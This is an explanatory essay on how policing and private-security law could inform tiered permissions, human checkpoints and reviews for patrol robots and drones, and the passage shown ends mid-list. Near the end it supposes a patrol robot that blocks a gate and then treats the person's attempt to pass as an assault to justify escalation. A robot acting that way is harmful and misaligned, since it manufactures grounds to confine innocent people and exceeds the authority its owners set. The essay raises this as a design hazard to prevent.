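# Graduated authority for physical AI agents: what policing and private-security law can teach

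## What it means to give an agent escalating authority

Graduated authority allows someone to do more to a person as the evidence against that person, or the danger they pose, increases. Police officers in the United States and in England and Wales work this way, as do private security guards, who have far fewer powers. They need a second person's approval for some steps and have to account for many afterwards. Robots and drones that choose some of their own actions now do part of the same patrolling and responding, and their owners have to decide what these machines may do to the people they encounter.

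Take a hypothetical case. At two in the morning a wheeled robot is patrolling a fenced warehouse yard. The yard is closed and has one gate, which stands open. A person is standing next to a parked trailer. The robot's speaker plays a request for the person's name and business, then a request to leave. The person does not answer and does not leave. The cameras pick up no weapon, no tools and no damage. No guard is on site, but an operator in another city can see the video. Depending on its equipment, the robot could now:

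- keep watching and recording
- speak again, or sound an alarm
- call a human: the operator, a guard or the police
- follow the person around the yard
- stop in the gateway, so that the person cannot get out
- touch the person, for instance by nudging them towards the gate
- hold the person until somebody arrives

Nothing in the video settles whether this is a thief, a driver who turned up early, or someone who is deaf or ill.

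### Authority, capability and autonomy

The patrol robot is a physical AI agent, meaning an AI system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out through a body, a vehicle or an actuator (a motor, arm or other moving part). Roboticists and lawyers often call this "sense-think-act". In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari adopt that wording to cover everything from ground patrol robots to drones. Their definition also includes machines that a person steers throughout, whereas a physical AI agent makes at least some of the choices itself.

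An agent's authority is what it is allowed to do, which can differ from what it is capable of doing. Ordinary workplaces routinely separate the two. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a governance scheme for AI agents at ExxonMobil, compares such an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still has to ask before starting. It adds that an organisation may also give a fairly weak system a lot of freedom within a narrow job. A human guard in the yard could almost certainly grab the silent stranger by the arm, but many security companies forbid their guards to do so.

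An owner can leave a capability out of a robot, which no employer can do with a guard. A robot without an arm, for example, cannot hold anyone's wrist. But a robot needs only wheels and some bulk to follow a person or block a gate, and in a yard with one exit, a robot parked in the gateway confines a person about as well as a grip would. Even the simplest patrol robot therefore needs rules about how it may use the abilities it has.

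Autonomy is a third, separate concept. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision that is not determined by capability. It can also vary by task. Isaacs and colleagues point out that the same robot may need an operator to control it directly for one task, travel to a chosen spot under supervision for another, and patrol unsupervised for a third.

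An agent's autonomy is distinct from its authority. A robot that patrols alone all night but is only permitted to film has a great deal of autonomy and very little authority. By contrast, Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot, a type of machine that people mostly steer by remote control. A scheme that grades machines by autonomy alone, as several published ones do, therefore does not specify what a machine may do to a person.

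### Tiers, checkpoints and reviews

A tier is a class of actions that are permitted under the same conditions. In the yard, watching people and speaking to them could sit in one tier, because the warehouse company might reasonably allow both with anybody on its land after hours. Holding someone would sit in a very different tier, if the company allowed it at all. Escalation is a move to a more intrusive or more harmful tier. In call centres and software operations, to "escalate" a problem commonly means to pass it to a more senior person. Under the definition used for policing and physical agents, calling the operator is not an escalation, though it may come just before one.

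A checkpoint is a point where an agent must stop until a designated human approves the next action. An after-action review is a required examination of a completed action by someone other than whoever took it.

Police organisations combine three devices that rest on these ideas, and it is an open matter how well each would carry over to machines.

One device is a permission that expands as certain conditions are met. For an officer, the conditions are how strong the evidence is that the person has committed a crime and how much danger the person presents at that moment. These vary independently. A burglar asleep in the house he broke into presents strong evidence and almost no danger, while a confused patient swinging a metal pipe may be dangerous without intending any crime. The person in the yard presents little of either, apart from being in a closed place at an odd hour. The device also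 needs someone to judge, on the spot, whether a condition holds. An officer makes that judgement and may later have to justify it with particular facts. For a robot, either a human makes it from a video feed or an engineer has to turn "danger" into something software can compute.

Authority can also depend on approval before the act. A US officer who wants to search a home ordinarily needs a warrant, which a judge or magistrate issues after considering the evidence. This leaves the decision to someone outside the investigation, but it causes delay, and courts accept that some emergencies cannot wait. Requiring a robot to get an operator's approval causes delay too, and someone must also design how the robot behaves while it waits, including when the operator does not answer.

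Reviewing an officer's actions afterward cannot undo a search or an injury, but it can improve how later cases are handled. An officer who expects a supervisor to read the report may act with more care, and a department can change its training after a bad incident. Deterrence depends on the officer caring about the consequences, and a robot probably has no equivalent concern. Learning from incidents may work better with machines, because a manufacturer can correct a whole fleet at once while a police chief has to retrain officers one class at a time, although a faulty correction would spread just as fast.

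### Where an officer's or a guard's authority comes from

Four kinds of rule fix what officers and guards may do. They differ in who writes them and in what follows from a breach.

Statutes create many of the powers themselves. In England and Wales, a constable who wants to search a pedestrian for stolen goods usually relies on the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will find them. A person searched without lawful grounds can sue. In the United States, state legislatures write much of the law on arrest, and many states also license guards.

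Constitutional case law limits authority mainly in the United States. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Supreme Court has decided how that rule applies to stops, arrests and the use of force. If an officer breaks the rule, a judge may exclude the evidence and the person affected may claim damages. These limits apply to government and those who act for it, so they usually do not cover ordinary private guards. England and Wales has no equivalent constitutional code. The nearest counterpart is the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires the police, as a public authority, to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

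Department policy is the set of rules a police force writes for its own officers. It can be stricter than the law, but it cannot permit what the law prohibits. A US department may, for example, forbid officers to shoot at moving cars in situations where a court might excuse the shot. An officer who breaks the policy may be retrained, suspended or dismissed, but US courts do not treat the breach in itself as a constitutional violation.

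Private contracts play a similar role for guards. The client and the security company agree on the service, and site instructions (post orders) set out what the guard should do on finding an intruder, often only to watch and report. A contract can narrow what a guard may do, but it cannot give the guard power over a stranger who never signed it. To detain that stranger lawfully, the guard needs a privilege, which is a legal justification for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Privileges come from statute or judge-made law.

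These contracts already cover robots. Knightscope, a California company that makes patrol robots, sells hardware, software and human guards under a single agreement, its chief executive told shareholders in *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (Li, 2026). The instructions that matter most each night for a robot in a private yard are therefore likely to be ones that the vendor and customer have agreed on. A court can order a company to pay and an employer can dismiss a guard, but all four kinds of rule can affect a robot only through whoever builds, owns or operates it.

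### The machines in use in 2026

Security patrol robots are the closest match to the warehouse case. In August, Knightscope (2026) reported 434 clients in 42 US states and expected to first deploy its new outdoor model, the K7, in the last quarter of the year. Li counted more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents in Network" and 4.4 million autonomous hours. The first figure is not a count of patrol robots alone, because Knightscope's products also include emergency phones, call boxes and stationary units, according to a summary of its 2025 filing on edgar.tools. The company's revenue more than tripled in a year, mainly because it had bought a business that supplies human guards.

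A rival, Asylon, puts four-legged robots on guard duty. Koetsier (2026) covered its October contract in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*. The fleet is still small if *美国机器狗替代保安降本增效，引发就业结构变革* (2026) is right. This August item from the Chinese technology site DoNews, a machine-written summary of Business Insider reporting, gave a figure of about 50 robot dogs at 25 customers, in a country with 1.3 million human guards. The figure is second-hand and best read as a rough order of magnitude.

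Boston Dynamics' Spot, the best-known robot dog, is mostly used to inspect equipment. It has logged 90,000 inspections in the company's work with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, according to International Business Times' *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* (2026). US Immigration and Customs Enforcement also has a contract to use Spot to search places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels at the south-western border, as Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. Robots of the same model can therefore have nearly the same capabilities but quite different authority, depending on whether they check machinery for a company or conduct searches for the government.

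Police drones reach emergencies before officers do. Chula Vista, California, began launching them from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018, and by about 2023 they had answered more than 16,000 calls, according to Isaacs and colleagues. Operators fly the drones from a control centre and tell officers on the ground what they see. The industry wants fewer operators per drone. In Lawrence's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), Adam Bry, who heads the drone maker Skydio, describes how police agencies could expand these programmes without adding an operator for every aircraft. If they do, each operator will have less attention for any one drone, which matters a good deal for a checkpoint that relies on the operator.

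California regulates driverless cars, which carry paying passengers there, but has no comprehensive framework for commercial humanoid robots, which are much earlier in development. San Francisco residents can hire a humanoid from Tau Robotics to clean for $30 an hour while remote human operators supervise it, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026). Observers disagree about how soon such robots will be common. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, told KQED that practical ones are at least ten years away, while Julie Lind of the local labour council said she was already seeing pilots in homes, factories and warehouses.

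On August 11, 2026, supervisors in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, voted unanimously to have staff draft an ordinance on commercial humanoids. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) lists permits, emergency kill switches and fire precautions among the requirements. The sponsor, Supervisor Ray Mueller, had argued that humanoids can behave unpredictably, obstruct evacuations and take service jobs, according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026).

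The draft that came back in September was broader. It covers robots that run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy where workers or the public can go, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). The supervisors voted 4-0 on September 15 to advance the draft, which would apply only in the county's unincorporated areas, according to Redwood City Pulse's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Final adoption was still pending three days later.

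A battery-powered patrol robot in a warehouse yard there would probably need a permit under that draft. To get one, its owner would have to disclose safety information, name the manufacturer, assess the economic impact and provide for any worker the robot displaced. None of the permit conditions in these news reports deals with whether the robot may block the gate while someone is inside.

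## Permissions that rise with evidence: stops, arrests and searches

US courts use two main standards of evidence to decide what a police officer may do to a suspect. Reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime, is enough for a brief stop. Probable cause is a higher standard that requires a fair probability, based on the known facts, of a crime or of finding evidence. An officer needs it to make an arrest, and a judge needs it to issue a search warrant.

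| Step | What the officer needs | What the officer may do | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary encounter | Nothing | Approach, ask questions, ask for consent to a search | When the person declines or walks away |
| Stop | Reasonable suspicion of a crime | Hold the person briefly and investigate | When the suspicion is gone or the purpose of the stop is complete |
| Frisk | A lawful stop, and reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous | Pat down outer clothing for weapons | When the officer knows whether there is a weapon |
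| Arrest | Probable cause | Take the person into custody and search them | When probable cause disappears, or if a judge does not confirm it, ordinarily within 48 hours |

Officers do not have to take these steps in order. One who sees a mugging can arrest the mugger without asking a question first.

### From conversation to frisk

A voluntary encounter needs no evidence because the other person can end it, but it can be hard to tell when a conversation has become a stop. US courts mostly ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave. Under the cases collected in Justia's *Detention Short of Arrest*, police can do a good deal before an encounter counts as a stop. In one case, immigration agents stood at the exits of a garment factory while their colleagues questioned the workers, and the Supreme Court held that the agents had not seized anyone. It reached the same result for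 officers who drove alongside a running man, noting that they had not used a siren or flashing lights, shown a weapon or blocked his path.

Nobody yet knows how a reasonable person would interpret the same behaviour from a robot. If a police robot parked in the only gateway of a yard, the factory case would suggest a voluntary encounter, but the car case, which emphasised a clear path, would suggest a stop. A cautious designer would always treat blocking someone's way out as a stop.

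The rules on frisks, and later those on stops, grew out of *Terry v. Ohio*. The abridged opinion in LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)* describes how Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with 39 years as a policeman, noticed two men on a street corner one afternoon in 1963. He could not say exactly what had caught his eye, only that "they didn't look right to me". He watched for 10 to 12 minutes. The men took turns walking past the same shop window and peering in, about a dozen trips in all, and a third man came over to talk to them. McFadden suspected they were planning an armed robbery. He followed them, said he was a police officer and asked for their names. When they mumbled something, he took hold of John Terry, patted the outside of his clothes and felt a pistol.

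The Court upheld the frisk. It asked whether McFadden's action was justified when it began, and whether its scope stayed reasonably related to that justification. An officer must point to specific facts and reasonable inferences from them, and a hunch is not enough. McFadden's first impression was a hunch, but he could properly keep watching because of it, since watching people on a public street needs no justification. He had grounds to touch Terry because of what he saw as he kept watching and could describe in court.

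A frisk needs its own grounds because its purpose is to protect people at the scene by finding weapons. Suspicion of a non-violent crime such as cheque fraud would not normally be enough. That purpose makes it doubtful that a robot needs the power at all. It also limits how far a frisk can go. In a 1993 case, the Supreme Court held that an officer went too far when he felt a small container in a man's pocket, could tell it was not a weapon, and kept manipulating it to find out what it was.

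The *Terry* opinion reports one side's argument for a form of graduated authority, that police need "an escalating set of flexible responses" matched to how much they know. The Court's holding was much narrower. Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, pointed out that a judge asked for a warrant beforehand would have had to refuse for lack of probable cause, so the police could now do on their own what no judge could authorise. A scheme for machines can have the same problem. If only the most serious actions require approval, the actions taken on the thinnest evidence will not be checked in advance.

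Later cases clarified what counts as reasonable suspicion without setting a formula. Being in a high-crime area is not enough, but police may stop someone there who runs at the sight of them without provocation. An unsupported anonymous tip is generally too little, yet in 2014 the Court found an anonymous emergency call about a particular truck that had swerved to be sufficient. Facts that are innocent individually can together justify suspicion.

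### When the permission ends

The clearest case on how long a stop may last is *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). According to the opinions on FindLaw, a Nebraska officer pulled Dennys Rodriguez over at 12:06 a.m. for driving on the shoulder of a highway. By 12:28 at the latest, the officer had checked the documents, explained a written warning and handed everything back. He then asked to walk his drug dog around the car. Rodriguez refused, and the officer made him wait until a second officer arrived. The dog signalled drugs seven or eight minutes after the warning, and the car contained a large bag of methamphetamine.

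In *Rodriguez v. United States*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that police may not extend a finished traffic stop for a dog sniff unless they reasonably suspect some other crime. The lower courts had considered a delay of seven or eight minutes too trivial to matter. The Court also rejected the government's argument that an officer who works quickly should be able to spend the time saved on an unrelated investigation. The appeals court later let the evidence against Rodriguez stand anyway, because the officer had relied in good faith on the older rule.

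A machine could not follow this rule with a simple timer. The Court has accepted a 20-minute stop where the driver's evasion caused much of the delay and the police worked diligently to resolve their suspicions. It rejected the much shorter delay in *Rodriguez* because the purpose of the stop was already complete. The machine would need to record why it was holding someone and let them go once that reason no longer applied.

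Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the majority had made a driver's rights depend on the officer's efficiency. He thought it arbitrary that a driver stopped by an officer with faster record-checking technology would have to be released sooner. For machines, this dependence seems more like an advantage. If a robot can check a delivery schedule in two seconds, there is little reason to let it hold a driver for ten minutes.

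A stop can also turn into an arrest without anyone announcing one. In *Florida v. Royer* (1983), officers at an airport took a traveller to an interrogation room and kept his ticket. The Court held that they had gone beyond what a stop allows and from that point needed probable cause. Under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), a judge must ordinarily rule on probable cause within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that police must release someone earlier if new facts remove the probable cause.

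### The rules in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have no general power to hold a pedestrian for questioning. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows them to detain and search someone if they have reasonable grounds for suspecting they will find stolen goods, weapons or certain other items. A separate statute covers drugs. Before searching, the officer must tell the person what the search is for and what the grounds are, whereas an officer in the United States may not have to explain the grounds until a court hearing months later. Police in England and Wales may keep the person only for as long as the search reasonably takes, and the official code of practice forbids them from stopping someone in the hope of finding grounds.

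As an exception, a senior officer who expects violence can authorise searches in a defined area for a limited period. Officers there can then search people without suspecting them individually.

English and US law differ more on arrest. An English constable needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence, which is nominally a lower standard than probable cause. But the constable must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary for one of the reasons the Act lists, such as preventing injury or allowing a prompt investigation. If the suspect would come to a voluntary interview, an arrest may be unlawful however strong the evidence. The US Constitution does not require this, and in *Atwater v. Lago Vista* (2001) the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a driver for a seat-belt offence punishable only by a fine. The English approach looks more useful for robots,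 because an owner could require a stated need as well as strong evidence before any serious action.

The two systems also differ on who must hold the suspicion. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), a case from Northern Ireland that English courts follow, the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally have grounds for suspicion. Those grounds may come from a briefing or an informant, but an order from a superior is not enough by itself. US law is looser and lets an officer stop someone because of another department's "wanted" notice, provided that whoever issued it had reasonable suspicion. An officer told only that "the system has flagged this man" would therefore probably find it harder to justify an arrest in London than a stop in Chicago.

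### Can a machine's alert count as suspicion?

American police already receive a steady flow of machine alerts. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes city "real-time crime centers" where cameras, plate readers and gunshot detectors send data to a central room. Patrol robots can add to these alerts. According to Isaacs and colleagues, some run software that detects preset events, such as a person in a restricted area.

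An officer forms a suspicion by establishing some facts and then inferring from them that a crime is likely. Michael Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) deals with software that makes this inference, which only people had made before. In the warehouse yard, a detector that reports "person present, yard closed" supplies a fact. If it reports "intruder", it has also made an inference that rules out an early delivery driver, and an operator who relies on it may have nothing to point to except the label. Where such an output is not enough by itself, Rich would have courts weigh it with all the other circumstances.

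The Supreme Court's closest guidance comes from *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-detection dog. The dog had twice signalled drugs at Clayton Harris's truck. Neither search found any drug it was trained to detect, though one turned up ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court had insisted on seeing a log of the dog's hits and misses in the field. The justices unanimously disagreed, and considered controlled tests better evidence because the testers know where the drugs are. Field records omit the cars a dog wrongly ignored, since nobody searches those, and they may count a dog as wrong when it has smelled drugs that are no longer there. If a dog has passed a sound test or training programme, a court may presume that its alert provides probable cause, but the defendant must be able to challenge the test, the handler and the particular alert.

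Part of this reasoning applies to machines, since an intruder whom a robot misses also leaves no record. But a camera has no equivalent of a lingering smell, so when it reports an intruder in an empty yard, it is wrong. Field records of false alarms are therefore better evidence about a camera's reliability than they were about Aldo's.

Lower courts have dealt with several kinds of alert:

- **Gunshot detectors.** In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car near the site of a ShotSpotter alert, where emergency callers had also reported gunfire. *Bang!*, a law review article on the technology, argues that police increasingly use such alerts to create reasonable suspicion where none exists, and that courts tend to defer when the stop was short and the officer's hunch proved right.
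- **Plate readers.** In an Arizona Court of Appeals (2024) case, an officer relied on records of a car's two earlier trips through Kingman to justify holding the driver until a drug dog arrived. The dog then alerted, so one automated record had bought the time to obtain another alert. A simple misreading can be dangerous as well: Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* mentions a driver whom police held at gunpoint after a reader got her plate wrong.
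- **Face recognition.** In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling takes Osorio's account as true for now, including the claim that the detective relied on the match alone. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank.

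According to Osorio's complaint, the department already had a policy of treating facial recognition matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not prevent his arrest. CBS News has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, June 2026).

The cases suggest that an alert can contribute to suspicion, and that an arrest based on a face match alone is legally weak. They give less guidance on how accurate a machine has to be. *The Automated Fourth Amendment* (Sinha, 2024) reviews numerous state and federal opinions and finds that courts do not insist on scrutinising the reliability of these tools. It argues that they should assess reliability whenever they decide whether a search or seizure was reasonable. *Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) proposes reliability hearings, and expert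 witnesses who can counter the belief that machines do not make mistakes. Neither remedy helps if the judge never learns that a machine was involved. In a Cleveland murder case, police applied for a search warrant without disclosing that they had relied on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio, which filed a brief supporting the defence. The trial judge threw out the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

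### How often is an alert right?

Controlled tests of the kind the justices favoured in *Harris* measure how often a detector catches real cases and how often it raises false alarms, but they don't measure the chance that a particular alert is correct. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are.

Suppose that one in every 500 people a patrol robot encounters is a real intruder. Its detector flags 99% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Over 50,000 encounters, the results would look like this:

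| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 499 | 49,401 | 49,900 |
| Total | 598 | 49,402 | 50,000 |

Of the 598 alerts, 99 are correct, or about 17%. The general formula, Bayes' rule, gives the same answer:

P(intruder | alert) = (0.99 × 0.002) / (0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 0.17

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, and five out of six people it flagged would still be innocent.

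Catching more intruders would barely help. Even if the detector never missed one, only 17% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 66%. A second check would raise it further. If a separate test with the same error rates re-examined all 598 people, it would flag about 98 intruders and 5 others, so 95% of the double alerts would be correct. This is why corroboration is worth requiring, but it only works if the two checks make different mistakes. A second camera running the same software would probably also mistake the early delivery driver for an intruder, whereas a call to the driver's dispatcher would reveal the error.

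The courts have not set a percentage for a stop, so it is unclear whether 17% would be enough, but officers' own suspicions are often wrong. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge ruled the city's stop practices unconstitutional after reviewing data on 4.4 million police stops. About 12% of the stops had ended in an arrest or a summons, and officers found a weapon in 1.5% of frisks. In England and Wales, roughly seven in ten searches lead to no further action, according to Home Office figures. These are crude measures, because a justified stop can still find nothing. They do suggest that a detector with a 17% success rate would not be obviously worse than some human policing, though that is a low standard.

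A more useful test is how the robot's action affects the other five people. Each loses a few seconds if the robot asks why they are there, but if it blocks the gate until a guard arrives, it confines five innocent people for every intruder it catches.

### Why courts avoid percentages

US judges have repeatedly declined to say what percentage the law requires. In *Harris*, the Supreme Court repeated that probable cause cannot be reduced to a precise number. For years the Court had used a fixed test for informants' tips, but it dropped the test in 1983 because failing any one requirement could defeat an otherwise strong case. Under the current approach, solid evidence on one point can make up for a weakness on another.

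A numerical threshold would also create awkward cases. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. The Court upheld the arrest of the front-seat passenger, reasoning that the men were probably acting together. Under a numerical threshold, the parties would have argued about whether one chance in three is enough.

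A deeper objection is that a statistic describes a group, while suspicion is supposed to concern an individual. If we know that 17% of flagged people are intruders, we still know nothing about a particular person except that the detector flagged them. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, an Iowa Law Review article, argues that the familiar problems with probabilistic evidence are even sharper for predictive algorithms. However, an experienced officer's judgement also rests on what similar people did in the past, and the officer cannot give its error rate.

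Software cannot avoid numbers so easily. A detector that outputs a score needs a cut-off, and if the owner does not choose one, the vendor's default applies. An owner who sets the cut-off deliberately can test it before anyone gets hurt, apply it identically to every visitor and require a higher score for blocking a gate than for playing a message. Afterwards, a reviewer can compare the promised error rate with the actual one, which is almost impossible with an officer's sense that something looked wrong.

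The owner gives up some flexibility in return. A guard can take account of a fact that nobody planned for, such as a stranger holding up a delivery note, but a fixed cut-off can't reflect it unless someone designed the system to detect it. A score of 0.9 also may not mean a 90% chance of being right, and even a well-calibrated score can become inaccurate when the robot moves to a different site. The detector in the example is right 17% of the time where one person in 500 is an intruder, but it would be right about 84% of the time at a site where one in 20 is.

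## Permissions that rise with threat: the police use of force

Probable cause allows an officer to arrest someone, but how much force the officer may use depends mostly on what the person does and who might get hurt. American police departments have traditionally regulated force with charts that match types of behaviour to suitable tools, while courts decide afterwards whether the force was reasonable.

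### The force continuum

A force continuum is a policy chart that matches levels of police force to levels of a person's resistance. Versions differ, but a typical American one has five levels:

| Level | What the officer does | What the person is usually doing |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Stands where the person can see the uniform or the marked car | Cooperating |
| Voice | Asks, explains, then gives orders | Hesitating or arguing |
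| Hands | Guides, holds or pins the person, or at the upper end punches and kicks | Going limp, refusing to move, pulling away |
| Less-lethal weapons | Uses pepper spray, a baton or a Taser, which fires darts that carry an electric current | Attacking the officer or someone else |
| Deadly force | Fires a gun, or does something else likely to kill | Threatening death or serious injury |

Presence counts as a level because people often change their behaviour as soon as they see an officer. Police call the weapons on the fourth level "less-lethal" because they occasionally kill. The chart that Mourtgos, Adams and Baty of the University of Utah studied allowed an officer to push or grab someone in response to passive resistance, and to use a baton, pepper spray or a Taser in response to active aggression.

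Officers do not have to start at the bottom of the chart. If someone lunges with a knife as an officer steps out of the car, the officer may go straight to the highest level of force. The chart sets a maximum level of force that depends on the person's behaviour, and some departments set it one level above the person's resistance so that the officer can gain control. The maximum should also fall when the person stops fighting, but many departments' policies do not say so. Sutton and Dahir (2025), in *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, reviewed policies from the 100 largest US cities, collected through 2023, and found that only 56% expressly required officers to reduce force as resistance decreases.

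A person can resist police without being dangerous, as when a protester wraps both arms around a lamp post, or be dangerous without resisting, as when a man stands quietly with a pistol in his hand. Most use-of-force charts base the lower levels on resistance and the top level on deadly threat. Software that implements such a chart would have to detect both resistance and danger.

### Graham and the reasonable officer

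The US constitutional test has no levels. It comes from the case of Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, who felt an insulin reaction coming on one day in 1984. A friend drove him to a shop for orange juice, but Graham saw the queue and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the friend's car. Graham got out, ran around the car twice, sat down on the kerb and briefly passed out. Other officers arrived and handcuffed him, and one said he was just drunk. By Graham's account, they shoved his face against the car's bonnet, threw him headfirst into a police car and refused to let him have the juice another friend had brought. Connor then heard that nothing had happened at the shop, and the officers drove Graham home with a broken foot and other injuries.

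Chief Justice Rehnquist, in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), held for the Court that any claim of excessive force during a stop or an arrest depends on objective reasonableness, judged from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene. He named three factors:

- how serious the suspected crime was
- whether the person posed an immediate threat to the officers or anyone else
- whether the person was actively resisting arrest or trying to flee

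Judges must not use hindsight, and they must allow for how quickly officers have to decide. An officer's motives, good or bad, do not affect whether the force was constitutional. This rule would suit machines, since nobody would have to work out what a robot intended. The justices did not decide whether the officers had treated Graham lawfully, but sent his case back for a lower court to apply the new test.

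Rehnquist gave the factors no weights and repeated an earlier warning that reasonableness is not capable of "precise definition or mechanical application". Others have since tried to make the test easier to use. In *Part II: The "No 20/20 Hindsight" Rule*, the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers compare the factors to a checklist of possible justifications, but add that the list is incomplete and that some items may not apply. The Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights Fourth Amendment Unreasonable Seizure of Person Excessive Force*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, also includes how long the officer had to decide, how the force compared with the need for it, and whether the officer tried to limit it. Jurors get a fairly detailed list of relevant facts but no method for weighing them.

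### Garner and the fleeing suspect

The Court had set a firmer rule for deadly force four years earlier, in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in 1974, two Memphis officers answered a burglary call. One of them, Elton Hymon, went behind the house and saw someone run across the yard and stop at a six-foot fence. With his torch he could see the suspect's face and hands but no weapon, and he was "reasonably sure" the suspect was unarmed. He shouted at him to halt. When the suspect started to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. The suspect, Edward Garner, was 15 and had taken ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law at the time let an officer use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled.

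The Court held, by six votes to three, that police may use deadly force on a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause to think that the suspect may well kill or badly injure someone. The officer should also give a warning where feasible. To justify shooting Garner, Hymon therefore needed evidence of danger as well as evidence of the crime.

Tennessee had relied on an old common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon they could not otherwise catch. The majority gave two reasons why the rule no longer made sense. The first was that almost all felonies had once carried the death penalty, and few still did. The second was that weapons had changed. When the rule developed, an officer could generally kill a suspect only in a hand-to-hand struggle that also put the officer at risk. Police could use deadly force from a distance to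 catch someone only after they began carrying handguns in the second half of the nineteenth century. A machine increases that distance, because the person who sends it may be in another city and in no danger. The Court's reasoning suggests that a rule written for officers within arm's reach needs a new justification before anyone applies it to a remote or autonomous machine.

The city of Memphis and its police also complained that the new rule would force officers to make impossible split-second judgements about danger. The majority replied that the old line between felonies and lesser crimes was no easier to apply, since an officer in pursuit cannot know the exact value of stolen property or whether the suspect has a previous conviction. A rule designed for a machine can likewise look precise on paper but fail in practice if the machine cannot observe, on the spot, the facts the rule depends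 on.

### Barnes and the seconds before a shooting

The most recent of the three cases concerns how far back a court should look. In April 2016, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill. His head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. He fired twice, killing Barnes. The first shot came two seconds after he stepped onto the sill.

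The lower courts considered only those two seconds. Under a "moment of threat" rule, they asked whether Felix was in danger when he fired, and concluded that an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. Federal appeals courts in three other regions used the same approach, according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit’s “Moment of the Threat” Doctrine*, a note by the law firm Weil, which had filed a brief supporting Barnes's side.

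All nine justices rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). A court must consider everything relevant that led up to the use of force, including the reason for the stop and what the officer and the driver had said and done. Earlier events can help either side. The Court cited a 2014 case in which police shot a driver whose car was almost stationary. The shots looked unnecessary on their own, but the driver had just led officers on a five-minute chase, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away.

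The Supreme Court did not decide whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, as this officer did by jumping onto the car. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for himself and three others, stressed that an officer has few good choices when a driver pulls away, because letting the car go, chasing it, shooting at its tyres and grabbing hold of it can each get somebody killed. He recognised that police could trace a driver later through the number plate, but doubted this would always work and worried that more drivers would flee if they knew police would not follow.

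After *Barnes*, a physical agent's log should begin when the encounter does, because a log that begins when the agent detects a threat would leave out much of what a court now considers. The undecided issue matters just as much. Suppose the patrol robot in the warehouse yard parks in the gateway, the stranger tries to squeeze past, and the robot's software classifies the contact as an assault. The robot has then produced the resistance that seems to justify its next step. A designer need not wait for the courts to resolve this. The scheme could provide that a danger the agent helped to create never allows it to move to a higher tier unless a human decides otherwise.

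### Necessity, proportionality and warnings

Force can be reasonable without being necessary. Suppose an officer could end a confrontation by stepping back and waiting, but uses a Taser instead. A US court might find this reasonable, because several responses can be reasonable in the same situation. Under a rule of necessity, the court would have to consider whether something less harmful would have worked.

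International standards take that stricter approach. In 1990, a United Nations crime congress in Havana adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. They are not a treaty, but human rights courts cite them. Their main rules are:

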